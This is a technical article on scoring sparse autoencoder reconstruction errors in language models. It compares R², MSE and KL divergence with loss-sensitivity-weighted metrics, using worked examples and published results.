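# Weighting sparse autoencoder reconstruction errors by loss sensitivity: Fisher and Hessian approximations compared with R-squared

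## What a sparse autoencoder reconstructs and how the error is scored

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a language model. It rewrites each activation, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that people can work out what each direction represents. The sum almost never matches the original activation exactly, so researchers need a way to measure the error. They usually use mean squared error or R², which measure only the distance between the two. An alternative is to use gradients, the Fisher information matrix or the Hessian to weight the error by how strongly it affects the language model's output.

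### The activation

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each token, gives a probability to every candidate for the next one. Most current models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. The model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and each layer computes an output from the vectors and adds it to them. The running total is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. The residual stream at each token has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

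An activation h is the value of the residual stream vector at one layer and one token. Its individual coordinates have no special status. In the simplified transformers that Elhage and colleagues analyse, rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. Interpretability researchers therefore look for meaningful directions rather than meaningful coordinates.

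SAEs can also be trained on the output of a single component, using the same formulas with h standing for that output. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) lists the residual stream, the attention sublayer and the feed-forward (MLP) sublayer as possible sites. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs at all three sites in two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

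### Encoder, sparse code, decoder

For an activation with d dimensions and a dictionary of n directions, with n much larger than d, the SAE computes

a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec = b_dec + Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ

The first line is the encoder, which produces the sparse code a, a list of n numbers called latents, most of them zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each active latent aⱼ by its direction dⱼ (a column of W_dec) and adds the results to give the reconstruction ĥ.

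Sparse autoencoders differ in how they keep the code sparse. The older method uses a ReLU for σ, which sets negative values to zero, and trains on ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖a‖₁, where the second term penalizes large latents. This penalty also shrinks every active latent towards zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this with TopK, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. He and colleagues use JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold, so the number of active latents varies from token to token. All three methods use plain squared distance as the reconstruction part of the training loss.

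The sparsity k is the number of active latents. Papers also write L0, usually for the average over tokens. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs for their benchmark, *SAEBench*, and recommend comparing methods at several sparsities between 20 and 200. Dictionary sizes vary more. The *SAEBench* SAEs have about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and the one that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 has 16 million.

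A reconstruction score means little without k, the number of active latents, and n, the dictionary size, because increasing either makes reconstruction easier. Both papers mention the degenerate limit of an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1, which could store one direction per activation and reconstruct every activation perfectly without explaining anything.

### Scores that need only h and ĥ

The reconstruction error is δ = ĥ − h. The table gives the common scores for N activations with mean μ. The last column uses a two-dimensional example with h = (3, 4) and ĥ = (3, 3), so δ = (0, −1). For the two scores defined over a whole set of activations, we assume that every activation has an error of this size and that their average squared distance from the mean is 4.

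| Score | Formula | Toy case |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (MSE) | (1/N) Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖² | 1 |
| Normalised error | ‖δ‖² / ‖h‖² | 0.04 |
| Relative error norm | ‖δ‖ / ‖h‖ | 0.2 |
| Cosine similarity | hᵀĥ / (‖h‖ ‖ĥ‖) | 0.99 |
| R² (variance explained) | 1 − Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − μ‖² | 0.75 |

The same error can look excellent under one metric and mediocre under another. MSE depends on the scale of the activations, so it is hard to compare between sites. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) note in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* that it varies a lot across layers and model sizes because later layers tend to have larger activations. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a reconstruction that is exactly half of h still scores a perfect 1.

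The gap between 0.04 and 0.75 comes from the denominator. The average of ‖h‖² equals ‖μ‖² plus the average squared distance from the mean. If the typical ‖h‖² in the toy case is 25, then 21 of that comes from the mean, which an SAE can reproduce with its bias vector alone. Unlike R², the score that divides by ‖h‖² gives the SAE credit for reproducing the mean.

Papers define normalized reconstruction error differently, sometimes under the same name. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) uses "NMSE" for the squared ratio ‖δ‖²/‖h‖². *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) uses it for the unsquared ratio ‖δ‖/‖h‖, so a value of 0.04 under the first definition would be 0.2 under the second. Gao and colleagues divide by the error of always predicting the mean, which makes their "normalized MSE" equal to 1 − R², and they compute it after centring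 each activation and scaling it to unit length.

R² also has two versions. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses the formula in the table. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and Gupte and colleagues instead use one minus the ratio of the error variance to the activation variance. This version ignores any constant offset in the error, so an SAE that added the same vector to every otherwise perfect reconstruction would still score 1, even though the language model would receive that error at every token.

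Researchers usually use correlation to answer questions such as whether the choice among these scores changes which SAE looks best. Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it equals 1 whenever one quantity always rises with the other, even if the relationship isn't a straight line.

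Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, compared MSE with R² and with cosine similarity across 610 SAEs from seven families. The Spearman correlations were −0.99 to −1.00 for R² and −0.97 to −0.99 for cosine similarity, negative because a low MSE is good. They concluded that reporting MSE alone does not change the rankings. That seems right for these scores, but the R² result is partly automatic, because SAEs on one layer of one model, scored on the same tokens, share the same R² denominator, so MSE and R² must rank them identically. The comparison also covers only scores that compare h with ĥ, so it gives no evidence that any of them tracks the effect on the language model.

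### Patching, cross-entropy and KL divergence

An evaluator patches the model by running it on a text, replacing the activation h with its reconstruction ĥ at the chosen layer, and letting the remaining layers compute as usual. The last layer outputs a logit z_v for each vocabulary entry v, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities, p_v = exp(z_v) / Σᵤ exp(z_u). We write p for the original model's distribution and q for the patched model's.

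Cross-entropy, measured here in nats, is −ln p(y), where y is the token that came next. The loss increase is the patched model's cross-entropy minus the original model's, averaged over tokens. An increase of 0.1 nats means the geometric mean probability of the correct token has fallen by about 10 per cent. Gao and colleagues call this increase delta cross-entropy, and He and colleagues call it delta LM loss. Many papers rescale it into a "loss recovered" score.

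The KL divergence, Σ_v p_v ln(p_v / q_v), compares the two distributions over the whole vocabulary and does not involve y. It is zero when patching leaves the output distribution unchanged and positive otherwise.

A vocabulary of two tokens shows how the loss increase and the KL divergence relate. Suppose the original model gives each token probability 0.5, and the patched model gives 0.4 to token A and 0.6 to token B. If A comes next, the loss rises by 0.223 nats. If B comes next, it falls by 0.182 nats, so a damaged activation can improve the loss on a single token by luck. The KL divergence is 0.020 nats, the average of the two changes under the original 50:50 odds. In general, the KL divergence is the expected loss increase when the next token is drawn from the original model's distribution p.

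*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) groups MSE, variance explained, cross-entropy and KL divergence under one heading, reconstruction fidelity. This grouping is common but a bit unfortunate. He et al. are more careful and treat variance explained as a secondary metric, because it measures error in the activation without accounting for how that error affects the model's performance.

### Gradient, Jacobian, Hessian

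Patching directly measures how the reconstruction error δ changes the loss. A score that predicts this change from δ must contain information about the layers after h, and derivatives are the standard way to get it. With the text held fixed, the loss can be treated as a function L(h) of that one activation.

- The gradient g = ∂L/∂h is a vector with d entries. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as one coordinate of h moves.
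- The Jacobian J = ∂z/∂h is a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry and d columns. The product Jδ is the first-order change in all the logits.
- The Hessian H = ∂²L/∂h² is a d × d matrix of second derivatives. It describes how the gradient itself changes as h moves, in other words how the loss curves.

Taylor's theorem puts the gradient and the Hessian together:

L(h + δ) − L(h) = gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

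For a smooth loss and small δ, the remainder shrinks like ‖δ‖³, so halving the error divides the remainder by about eight. When the evaluator patches many tokens at once, the formula still holds with all the errors stacked into one vector, and H then includes terms that link errors at different tokens.

In the two-token example, h can be a single number, the logit of A minus the logit of B. Patching moves it from 0 to −0.405. If A comes next, the gradient is −0.5 and the second derivative is 0.25, so the first-order term is 0.203 and the second-order term is 0.021. Their total, 0.223, matches the exact loss increase to three decimals. If B comes next, only the gradient changes sign, so the total is −0.203 + 0.021 = −0.182. Averaging over the two outcomes cancels the first-order terms and leaves 0.021, close to the exact KL divergence of 0.020.

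The cancellation matters for reading the literature because papers differ on whether they keep the gradient term. *LSVD* (2026), a paper on compressing vision-language models, uses the same expansion for a change in the weights and drops the gradient term because a pretrained model is close to a stationary point. That argument does not carry over to activations, because training adjusts the weights until the average gradient with respect to them is small, and h is not a weight. On a single token, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is p minus a vector with a 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere, which is zero only if the model gave the correct token probability 1. Averaging over many tokens can remove the gradient term, to the extent that the model's probabilities match how often each token actually follows.

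For KL divergence, the first-order term is exactly zero on every token. *IO-SVD* (2026), also about compression, derives this for the logits. The gradient of the divergence is q − p, which is zero at the starting point because q = p there. *FishBack* (2026) extends the result to the activation, where the divergence is ½δᵀGδ plus a third-order remainder, and G is the pullback Fisher matrix.

Most of the candidate scores therefore have the form δᵀMδ and differ in the matrix M. Squared error is the case where M is the identity, which weights errors in every direction equally. There is some direct evidence that equal weighting is wrong for real SAEs. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirmed an earlier finding that an SAE's reconstruction shifts the next-token probabilities significantly more than a random point at the same distance from h, even though both have the same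 squared error. The gap generally narrows when the random directions have statistics similar to those of real activations, by an amount that depends on the layer, so part of it may come from the choice of comparison.

An evaluator who knows the error δ could score it by its length, its product with the gradient, or a quadratic form built from the Fisher matrix or the Hessian. These scores require very different amounts of computation, and the question is which one best predicts how patching affects the model.

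## Measuring the loss change that a metric has to predict

Patching gives the reference value that any score computed from δ has to predict. The evaluator makes several choices when patching, and published figures that look comparable often come from different choices.

### The two runs

1. Run the original model on a text. At every position, store the activation h at the chosen layer, the loss on the token that came next and, for KL divergence, the full set of logits.
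2. Pass each stored h through the SAE to get ĥ.
3. Run the model again with ĥ in place of h. Only the layers after the chosen one need to run, because nothing before it has changed.
4. At each position, subtract the original loss from the patched loss, or compute the KL divergence between the two distributions.
5. Average over positions, and keep the individual values.

Both runs must use the same tokens. Losses on single tokens range from almost zero to more than ten nats, so if the two averages came from different texts, that variation could easily hide a difference of 0.1 nats. The loss change on each token matters too, because a metric that gives one number per token has to be compared with one loss change per token.

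Most evaluators patch every position at once. Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so the loss at position 50 then reflects the errors at all positions up to 50 and any interactions between them. An evaluator can instead patch a single position and add up the KL divergence there and at every later position. This isolates the effect of one δ, but it takes 128 separate runs for a sequence of 128 tokens. The reference has to include the same effects as the metric. If a metric covers only the effect of δ on the prediction at its own position, testing it against a fully patched run will count the effects that attention carries forward as prediction error.

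Evaluators also have to decide how to handle special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text. *SAEBench* (Karvonen and colleagues) masks them because some SAEs were not trained on them. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google's release of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models, excludes them when averaging the results. However, a patch at an excluded position can still affect later predictions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies unusually large activation values that attract attention from other tokens. In Llama 3.1, these occur mainly at the start marker, and if an SAE reconstructs the activation there badly, every later prediction can suffer. Evaluators should therefore report whether they patched the special positions.

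The mean is the usual summary of the loss change, but a few tokens can dominate it. Suppose patching raises the loss by 0.01 nats on 99 tokens and by 5 nats on the hundredth. The mean is 0.06 nats, and the single bad token accounts for 83 per cent of the total. The median is 0.01 nats, which would make this SAE look almost harmless. Correlations between a metric and the loss change have the same problem, since a Spearman correlation over these tokens mostly reflects the order of the 99 mild cases, while a Pearson correlation depends heavily on the bad one. A high percentile, such as the 99th, is worth reporting next to the mean.

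Evaluations vary a lot in the text they use. The table also includes *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a paper on SAEs with fewer parameters, which gives its protocol in unusual detail.

| Evaluation | Text | Tokens before masking | Main score from patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | OpenWebText | 3,200 × 128 ≈ 410,000 | Loss recovered, with KL divergence as an extra |
| McDougall and colleagues | Same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text | 2,048 × 1,024 ≈ 2.1 million | Loss increase |
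| *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* | Held-out sequences from The Pile | 1,000 × 128 = 128,000 | Loss recovered |

Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs on The Pile, so their test also measures some transfer to new text, while the other two stay close to the training distribution. An SAE that makes the model worse at using distant context will also look better on shorter sequences, because the average prediction has about 64 tokens of context in a 128-token sequence and about 512 in a 1,024-token sequence.

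### Cross-entropy or KL divergence

The two targets are closely related, and a short derivation gives the exact difference. As before, p is the original model's distribution and q the patched model's. Let r be the true distribution of the next token in a given context. If token v comes next, the loss increase is ln p_v − ln q_v. Averaging over r, and then writing r as p + (r − p), gives

expected loss increase = Σ_v r_v (ln p_v − ln q_v) = KL(p‖q) + Σ_v (r_v − p_v)(ln p_v − ln q_v)

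The second term is zero if the model's probabilities are exactly right in that context. No real model achieves this everywhere, but over a whole text it is enough for the model's mistakes, r − p, to be unrelated to the changes that patching makes. Ordinary calibration, where tokens given a probability of 30 per cent come next 30 per cent of the time, mostly meets this condition, but it can fall short if the patched model's output carries information about the next token that the original's output lacks.

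KL divergence and the change in expected loss can have opposite signs when the original model is overconfident. Suppose the original gives two tokens probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the true frequencies are 0.6 and 0.4, and patching flattens the prediction to 0.8 and 0.2. The KL divergence is 0.037 nats and the second term is −0.243, so the SAE improves the model's predictions, lowering the expected loss by 0.207 nats. *C²R* (2026), a paper on a training penalty for SAEs, notes that its cross-entropy score is 1 or more when the patched loss is no higher than the original, and it also reports a KL score. KL divergence is positive whenever patching changes the predictions, even if it improves them.

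KL divergence is also less noisy than the measured loss change. In the earlier example of two equally likely tokens, the loss changes by +0.223 or −0.182 depending on which token appears, with a mean of 0.020. An evaluator would need about 10,000 such tokens to reduce the standard error of that mean to 0.002. The KL divergence is 0.020 at every such token because it averages over both possible outcomes.

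Researchers disagree about whether an SAE ought to preserve the loss or the output distribution. A common argument for KL divergence is weaker than it looks because it considers only a single token. In this argument, the original and patched models both give the correct token probability 0.5 but disagree about the rest, so the loss increase is zero although the distributions differ. Suppose the original probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and patching swaps the last two. If the model is calibrated, the second token comes next in 40 per cent of such contexts, and the loss rises by 1.386 nats. In another 10 per cent, the third token comes next and the loss falls by the same amount. The average increase across all such contexts is 0.416 nats, which equals the KL divergence.

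Those who favour KL divergence and those who favour cross-entropy disagree mainly about contexts where the model is wrong. The first group holds that an SAE should explain the model as it is, including its mistakes, so a reconstruction that improves the model's predictions by accident has still failed. The second group regards many small shifts among tokens that did not come next as noise that nobody needs to explain, but takes a fall in the probability of the correct token as good evidence that the reconstruction lost something the model had computed. This second view has difficulty with a model that is confidently wrong. If the reconstruction changes which wrong answer the model gives, it has lost an interesting piece of behaviour, yet cross-entropy may hardly change. KL divergence also reduces the problem of noise, because it weights each token by its original probability and so gives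 little weight to small shifts among unlikely tokens.

The choice between KL divergence and loss increase may not matter much when comparing SAEs. Gao and colleagues found that mean squared error had a clean power-law relationship with both when they fixed the sparsity and varied only the dictionary size. In a replication on GPT-2 with ten training seeds, Delisle and Tan ranked features by each target, and their main finding held either way. For testing a metric of the form δᵀMδ, KL divergence is the better primary target, because it has no first-order term in δ and its values are less noisy. The loss increase is worth reporting too, because most papers publish it and because a metric that keeps the gradient term predicts the loss on one particular next token, which KL divergence cannot check.

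### Loss recovered and its denominator

A loss increase of 0.3 nats is hard to judge on its own, so many papers put it on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. This needs a third run, in which the evaluator replaces the activation with a vector of zeros ("zero ablation"). The score is

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_patched) / (L_ablated − L_original)

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives an equivalent formula and notes that an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0 per cent and a perfect one scores 100 per cent. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025), which studies SAEs built from several expert networks, uses the same three runs.

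Suppose the original loss is 3.0 nats, the patched loss is 3.3 and the ablated loss is 12.0. Loss recovered is then 8.7 / 9.0, or 96.7 per cent. But the loss has risen by 10 per cent, and the geometric mean probability of the correct token has fallen by 26 per cent. Loss recovered would fall below 90 per cent only if the SAE added more than 0.9 nats to the original loss.

The score is high because the denominator is large. Setting the whole residual stream to zero leaves the later layers with almost no information about the input. For comparison, a model that gave equal probability to 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats. The SAE is therefore being compared with a model that barely works, and nearly any reconstruction would do better.

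In the clearest real example, Gao and colleagues put their SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, and it scored 98.2 per cent on this measure. The same patched model's loss matched that of a model trained with about 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The comparison with compute is easier to interpret, but it requires a curve of loss against training compute for the same family of models, which outside researchers rarely have. It also shows that the same increase in nats isn't equivalent across models. Each further reduction in loss takes more compute as the loss gets lower, so an increase of half a nat undoes more training in a strong model than in a weak one.

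A baseline with a smaller loss increase gives the same SAE a lower score. If replacing each activation with the mean activation gave a loss of 6.0 instead of 12.0, the SAE in the example would score 90 per cent. *How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance*, a forum post, uses this mean baseline and reports the fraction of loss that the SAE adds instead of the fraction it recovers, so the SAE in the example would have a "performance hit" of 10 per cent. A commenter on the post recommends plotting the logarithm of the loss increase, which seems sensible when comparing good SAEs. With the zero baseline, increases of 0.03 and 0.3 nats give scores of 99.7 and 96.7 per cent, which look almost the same although one increase is ten times the other.

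The denominator also varies with the site. Zeroing the output of one attention or MLP sublayer leaves the rest of the residual stream intact, so it usually raises the loss less than zeroing the whole stream. McDougall and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the loss increase in nats. They found that the increase was consistently higher for SAEs on the residual stream than for those on the sublayers, even though the fraction of variance unexplained (1 − R²) was roughly the same at all three sites. Loss recovered would tend to reduce that difference, because the site with the largest loss increase also tends to have the largest denominator.

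Papers differ in how they report the loss change. He and colleagues report the increase in nats, as do Delisle and Tan, who call it the splice cost. *SAEBench* and recent papers such as *Aligned Training* and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* report it relative to zero ablation. A reader can convert between the two measures only if the paper gives the original and ablated losses.

Neither version measures whether the latents are meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with SAEs whose encoder or decoder was frozen at random values. The frozen SAEs did only modestly worse on cross-entropy and KL divergence. SAEs whose random decoder could be adjusted slightly came close to fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them. The loss change is the right target for a metric of reconstruction error, but an SAE could do well on it and still be useless for interpretation.

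### Why anyone wants a proxy

Patching takes little compute. Karvonen and colleagues report that their core metrics, which include sparsity as well as loss recovered, take about nine minutes per SAE on a single RTX 3090 with the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. A proxy that only reproduced the average loss increase of one SAE would save very little, so a useful proxy has to offer something that patching does not.

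One such thing is the location of the damage. Patching gives one number for the whole of δ. An evaluator could patch in one component of the error at a time, but that takes a run for every direction, and the components may interact. A quadratic score splits up by itself. If M is symmetric with eigenvectors u_i and eigenvalues λ_i, then

δᵀMδ = Σᵢ λᵢ (u_iᵀδ)²

An error might have components 3 and 0.5 along two eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are 0.01 and 4. The first component makes up 97 per cent of the squared length but contributes only 0.09 to the score. The second contributes 1.0, or 92 per cent of the total, so fixing the smaller component would lower the score more.

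Ranking features raises a similar problem on a larger scale. Delisle and Tan define a feature's importance as the loss increase when they set its latent to zero in the reconstruction. Their dictionaries have four features per activation dimension, so a model with 768 dimensions requires 3,072 separate ablations, and wide dictionaries have millions of features. A proxy could score all of them from one set of derivatives, though the amount of computation depends on the method. But the ranking it would approximate is imperfect. In the models with the largest outlier activations, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start. Groups of features jointly reconstructed one dominant direction while their other components cancelled out, so removing one feature broke the cancellation. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each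 feature outside the dominant direction, they still got 88 to 100 per cent of the average loss increase in the four models they tested. A feature's measured importance therefore depends partly on which other features are in the dictionary.

A proxy can also serve as a training signal. Training directly on KL divergence, as McDougall and colleagues do in a short final phase for a few SAEs, requires running the later layers forwards and backwards at every step.

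The last use is comparing many SAEs across architectures, sparsities and checkpoints. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, took 232 snapshots from 16 training runs. At nine minutes each, evaluating them would take about 35 hours. With stored activations and a fixed M, an evaluator could score each snapshot without running the language model again. Detecting small differences between SAEs also requires a metric with little noise. Chanin trained four variants of one architecture, with three random seeds each, and only seven of 34 metrics separated the variants clearly enough to rule out chance. Four of the seven were the core reconstruction metrics, and none of the *SAEBench* metrics he was auditing was nearly as stable between checkpoints as mean squared error. A weighted score would have to keep most of that stability, though Chanin also points out that a perfectly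 repeatable metric can still measure the wrong thing.

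## How R-squared can rank reconstructions wrongly

R² weights squared error equally in every direction and at every token, while the loss increase depends on how sensitive the later layers are to that error. Even with only two directions, R² and the loss increase can rank SAEs differently.

Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along direction 1 and 1 along direction 2. The later layers react weakly to direction 1 and strongly to direction 2, with sensitivities of 0.01 and 1. These sensitivities are the diagonal entries of M in δᵀMδ, and ½δᵀMδ approximates the loss increase. SAE A reconstructs direction 2 perfectly but has a mean squared error of 4 along direction 1. SAE B reconstructs direction 1 perfectly but outputs the mean activation along direction 2 at every token.

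| | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error along direction 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Squared error along direction 2 | 0 | 1 |
| R² | 1 − 4/101 = 0.960 | 1 − 1/101 = 0.990 |
| Loss increase (nats) | ½ × 0.01 × 4 = 0.02 | ½ × 1 × 1 = 0.5 |

SAE B has the higher R² but raises the loss 25 times as much. An SAE that dropped direction 1 would also raise the loss by 0.5 nats, but its R² would be 0.01.

R² wrongly ranks SAE B above SAE A because its numerator counts a unit of squared error as equally harmful in both directions. The denominator explains why B can lose a whole direction and still score 0.990, because direction 1 supplies 100 of the 101 units of variance. A large denominator raises the score of every SAE on that layer and shrinks the differences between them. But SAEs on the same layer share a denominator, so it can reverse a ranking only when an evaluator compares R² across layers or models.

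The numerator also weights errors equally at every token, although in real models the same error does more harm at some tokens than at others. The example doesn't show this problem because its sensitivities are the same at every token.

Dividing the error along each direction by that direction's variance ranks the two SAEs correctly here, since SAE A misses 4 per cent of direction 1 and SAE B misses 100 per cent of direction 2. This works only because the sensitivities in the example are the inverse of the variances. If direction 2 barely affected the later layers, with a sensitivity of 0.001, dropping it would raise the loss by 0.0005 nats and R² would have ranked the SAEs correctly. Whether R² misleads in practice therefore depends on how variance and sensitivity are related in real models.

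### One direction with most of the variance

Real activations can be even more lopsided than the example. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, one direction accounts for between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance. The massive activations described earlier cause this by pushing a few tokens very far along that direction.

If w is the share of variance along that top direction, the unexplained variance splits into two parts:

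1 − R² = w × (unexplained share along it) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share elsewhere)

The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained reproduce the top direction almost exactly, and less than 0.3 per cent of their squared error lies along it. The first term can therefore be dropped, which makes the unexplained share of variance in the other directions about (1 − R²)/(1 − w). For Qwen 2.5 7B this is 0.00037/0.00112, or 33 per cent. A reconstruction that kept only the mean and the top direction would have an R² of 0.9989 on this model, so how well an SAE reconstructs the other directions can only move R² between 0.9989 and 1.

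The table gives four of their models. Every SAE has k = 64 and four latents per activation dimension.

| Model | Variance along top direction | R² | Unexplained elsewhere | Loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.9996 | 33% | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.996 | 14% | 0.081 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 95.5% | 0.987 | 28% | 0.238 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 0.933 | 22% | 0.080 |

The SAE on Gemma 2 9B has the lowest R² and the smallest loss increase. Delisle and Tan do not correlate the two measures, but their figures for nine models give a Spearman correlation of −0.08 between unexplained variance and loss increase. If R² ranked the models correctly by loss increase, the correlation would be close to 1. When the top direction is left out, the correlation between the remaining unexplained share and the loss increase is still only 0.15. Nine points are very few, and the loss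 figures come from a single training seed and about 18,000 predictions per model. Still, the inflated denominator seems to be only part of the problem.

When Delisle and Tan replaced GPT-2's component along the top direction with its overall average, the loss rose by 0.80 nats. When they used the average for each token position instead, it rose by only 0.004 nats. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding increases were 2.01 nats and zero. So in these two models, R² mostly measures whether the SAE has reproduced a quantity that token position nearly determines. In Qwen 2.5 7B, however, even the position average raised the loss by 1.86 nats, so an SAE on that model has to carry information along the top direction that position doesn't provide.

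The same experiment gives a rough check on whether variance tracks importance. In Pythia 160M, the top direction accounts for 92.4 per cent of the variance and the next one for 0.69 per cent. Removing the variation along them raised the loss by 0.223 and 0.022 nats respectively. Per unit of variance, removing the second direction raised the loss about 13 times as much. This probably overstates the difference for small errors, because moving a few tokens an enormous distance can raise the loss only by a limited amount. The pattern doesn't hold in every model. Removing the second direction left Qwen's loss unchanged and slightly lowered Gemma 2 9B's.

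R² is hard to compare between layers for the same reason it is hard to compare between models. In Pythia 160M, the top direction accounts for 5 per cent of the variance at the embedding, 93 per cent at layer 4 and 45 per cent at layer 10. An SAE that reconstructed the top direction exactly and missed 15 per cent of the remaining variance would score 0.99 at layer 4 and 0.92 at layer 10. A plot of its R² against depth would mostly show how the top direction's share of the variance changes.

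Within one model and layer, the compressed R² scale mainly makes improvements look small. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on activations with the top direction removed, then added that direction back to the reconstruction. On Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised R² only from 0.99963 to 0.99976 but cut the loss increase by 44 per cent, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. R² still ranked the two methods correctly. Reporting 1 − R², which fell by 34 per cent, would have made the improvement easier to see.

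Other evidence suggests that plain squared error does reasonably well on a single site. Three sets of JumpReLU SAEs on GPT-2 left 12.0, 14.0 and 16.3 per cent of the variance outside the top direction unexplained, and their patched losses were in the same order, at 4.086, 4.099 and 4.126 nats. This is a fairly easy test, because the better SAEs also used more latents per token, which tends to improve both measures. Whitening, which rescales the directions towards equal variance before training, is a harder case. On Qwen it cut the error outside the top direction by 39 per cent but multiplied the total error by 2.4. The whitened SAE would therefore rank worse by R² but better if the top direction were left out, and only measuring the patched loss could show which ranking is right.

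How much this inflates R² for publicly released SAEs depends on preprocessing. Delisle and Tan divided the unexplained share outside the top direction by the total unexplained share, so a ratio of 1 means no inflation. The median ratio was 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and 98.8 for Qwen Scope. OpenAI's SAEs work on centred and rescaled activations, and for one of them the ratio rises from 1.03 to 10.9 if an evaluator scores it in the original activation space. The same SAE can therefore have quite different R² values depending on whether the evaluator computes them before or after undoing the normalization.

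### Two Pythia models

In a small case from February 2026, R² and the loss rank two models in opposite orders, though the case also shows how easily such a result can disappear. It comes from *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, an unreviewed research log about TopK SAEs on Pythia, a family of open models. The log covers 36 SAEs, one for each combination of two models (70M and 410M parameters), three depths and six sparsities. Each SAE was trained on 10 million tokens, and the evaluation used about 51,000 held-out tokens.

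The log scores the patched loss as one minus the loss increase divided by the original loss. A score of 1 means no damage, 0 means the loss has doubled, and negative scores are possible. There is no ablated run, so these figures are not comparable with "loss recovered". At the middle layer with k = 8, the results were:

| | Pythia 70M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.807 | 0.961 |
| Patched-loss score | 0.340 | 0.235 |
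| Squared error per token | 43.7 | 161.3 |
| Total variance per token | 226.7 | 4,131.1 |
| Relative error norm | 0.509 | 0.576 |

The SAE on the larger model (410M) explains 96 per cent of the variance, but patching in its reconstructions raises the loss by 76.5 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the smaller model. The squared error per token is 3.7 times larger in the larger model, but the variance is 18 times larger, so R² is higher.

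At the middle layer of the 410M model, one direction again has most of the variance. The participation ratio is the squared sum of the variances along the principal directions divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 when a single direction has all the variance and d, the number of directions, when all have the same amount. The logged ratio for this layer is 1.18, so the top direction has between 85 and 92 per cent of the variance.

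The relative error norm ranks the two models correctly without a gradient or Fisher matrix. The error averages 0.576 times the length of the activation. R² can still reach 0.961 because it pools all tokens before dividing, so a few very long activations that the SAE reconstructs well can outweigh the rest.

The relative error norm is not reliable in general, though. A separate run at the middle layer added a third model, Pythia 160M. At k = 8, the loss scores from the smallest model to the largest were 0.372, 0.331 and 0.269, so the smallest model was best. The relative error norms were 0.506, 0.485 and 0.574, which wrongly puts the 160M model first. Cosine similarity also ranked the 160M model first. Both metrics ordered two of the three pairs of models correctly, and R² ordered none correctly.

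The 95 per cent intervals for the loss scores at k = 8 overlap heavily (0.169 to 0.469 and 0.050 to 0.382), and each SAE was trained with only one seed. Still, the direction was the same at all six sparsities, with the larger model having a higher R² and a lower loss score each time. In the three-model run, however, the pattern held only at k = 8 and k = 16. When sparsity varies along with model size, the correlation between R² and the loss score in the log is 0.91 in early layers, 0.47 in middle layers and 0.70 in late ones. R² is therefore still informative about large differences in SAE quality, even in this study.

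The bigger problem was undertraining. An SAE on a wider model has more latents to train, and 10 million tokens left many of them unused. *Transport Geometry as a Testable Hypothesis?* (mongoobi, 2026), the second part of the log, repeated the k = 8 comparison with longer training. Each difference is the 410M model's value minus the 70M model's.

| Training tokens | Seeds | Difference in R² | Difference in patched-loss score |
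|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4 | +0.150 | −0.099 |
| 50 million | 1 | +0.108 | +0.018 |
| 100 million | 3 | +0.096 | +0.009 |

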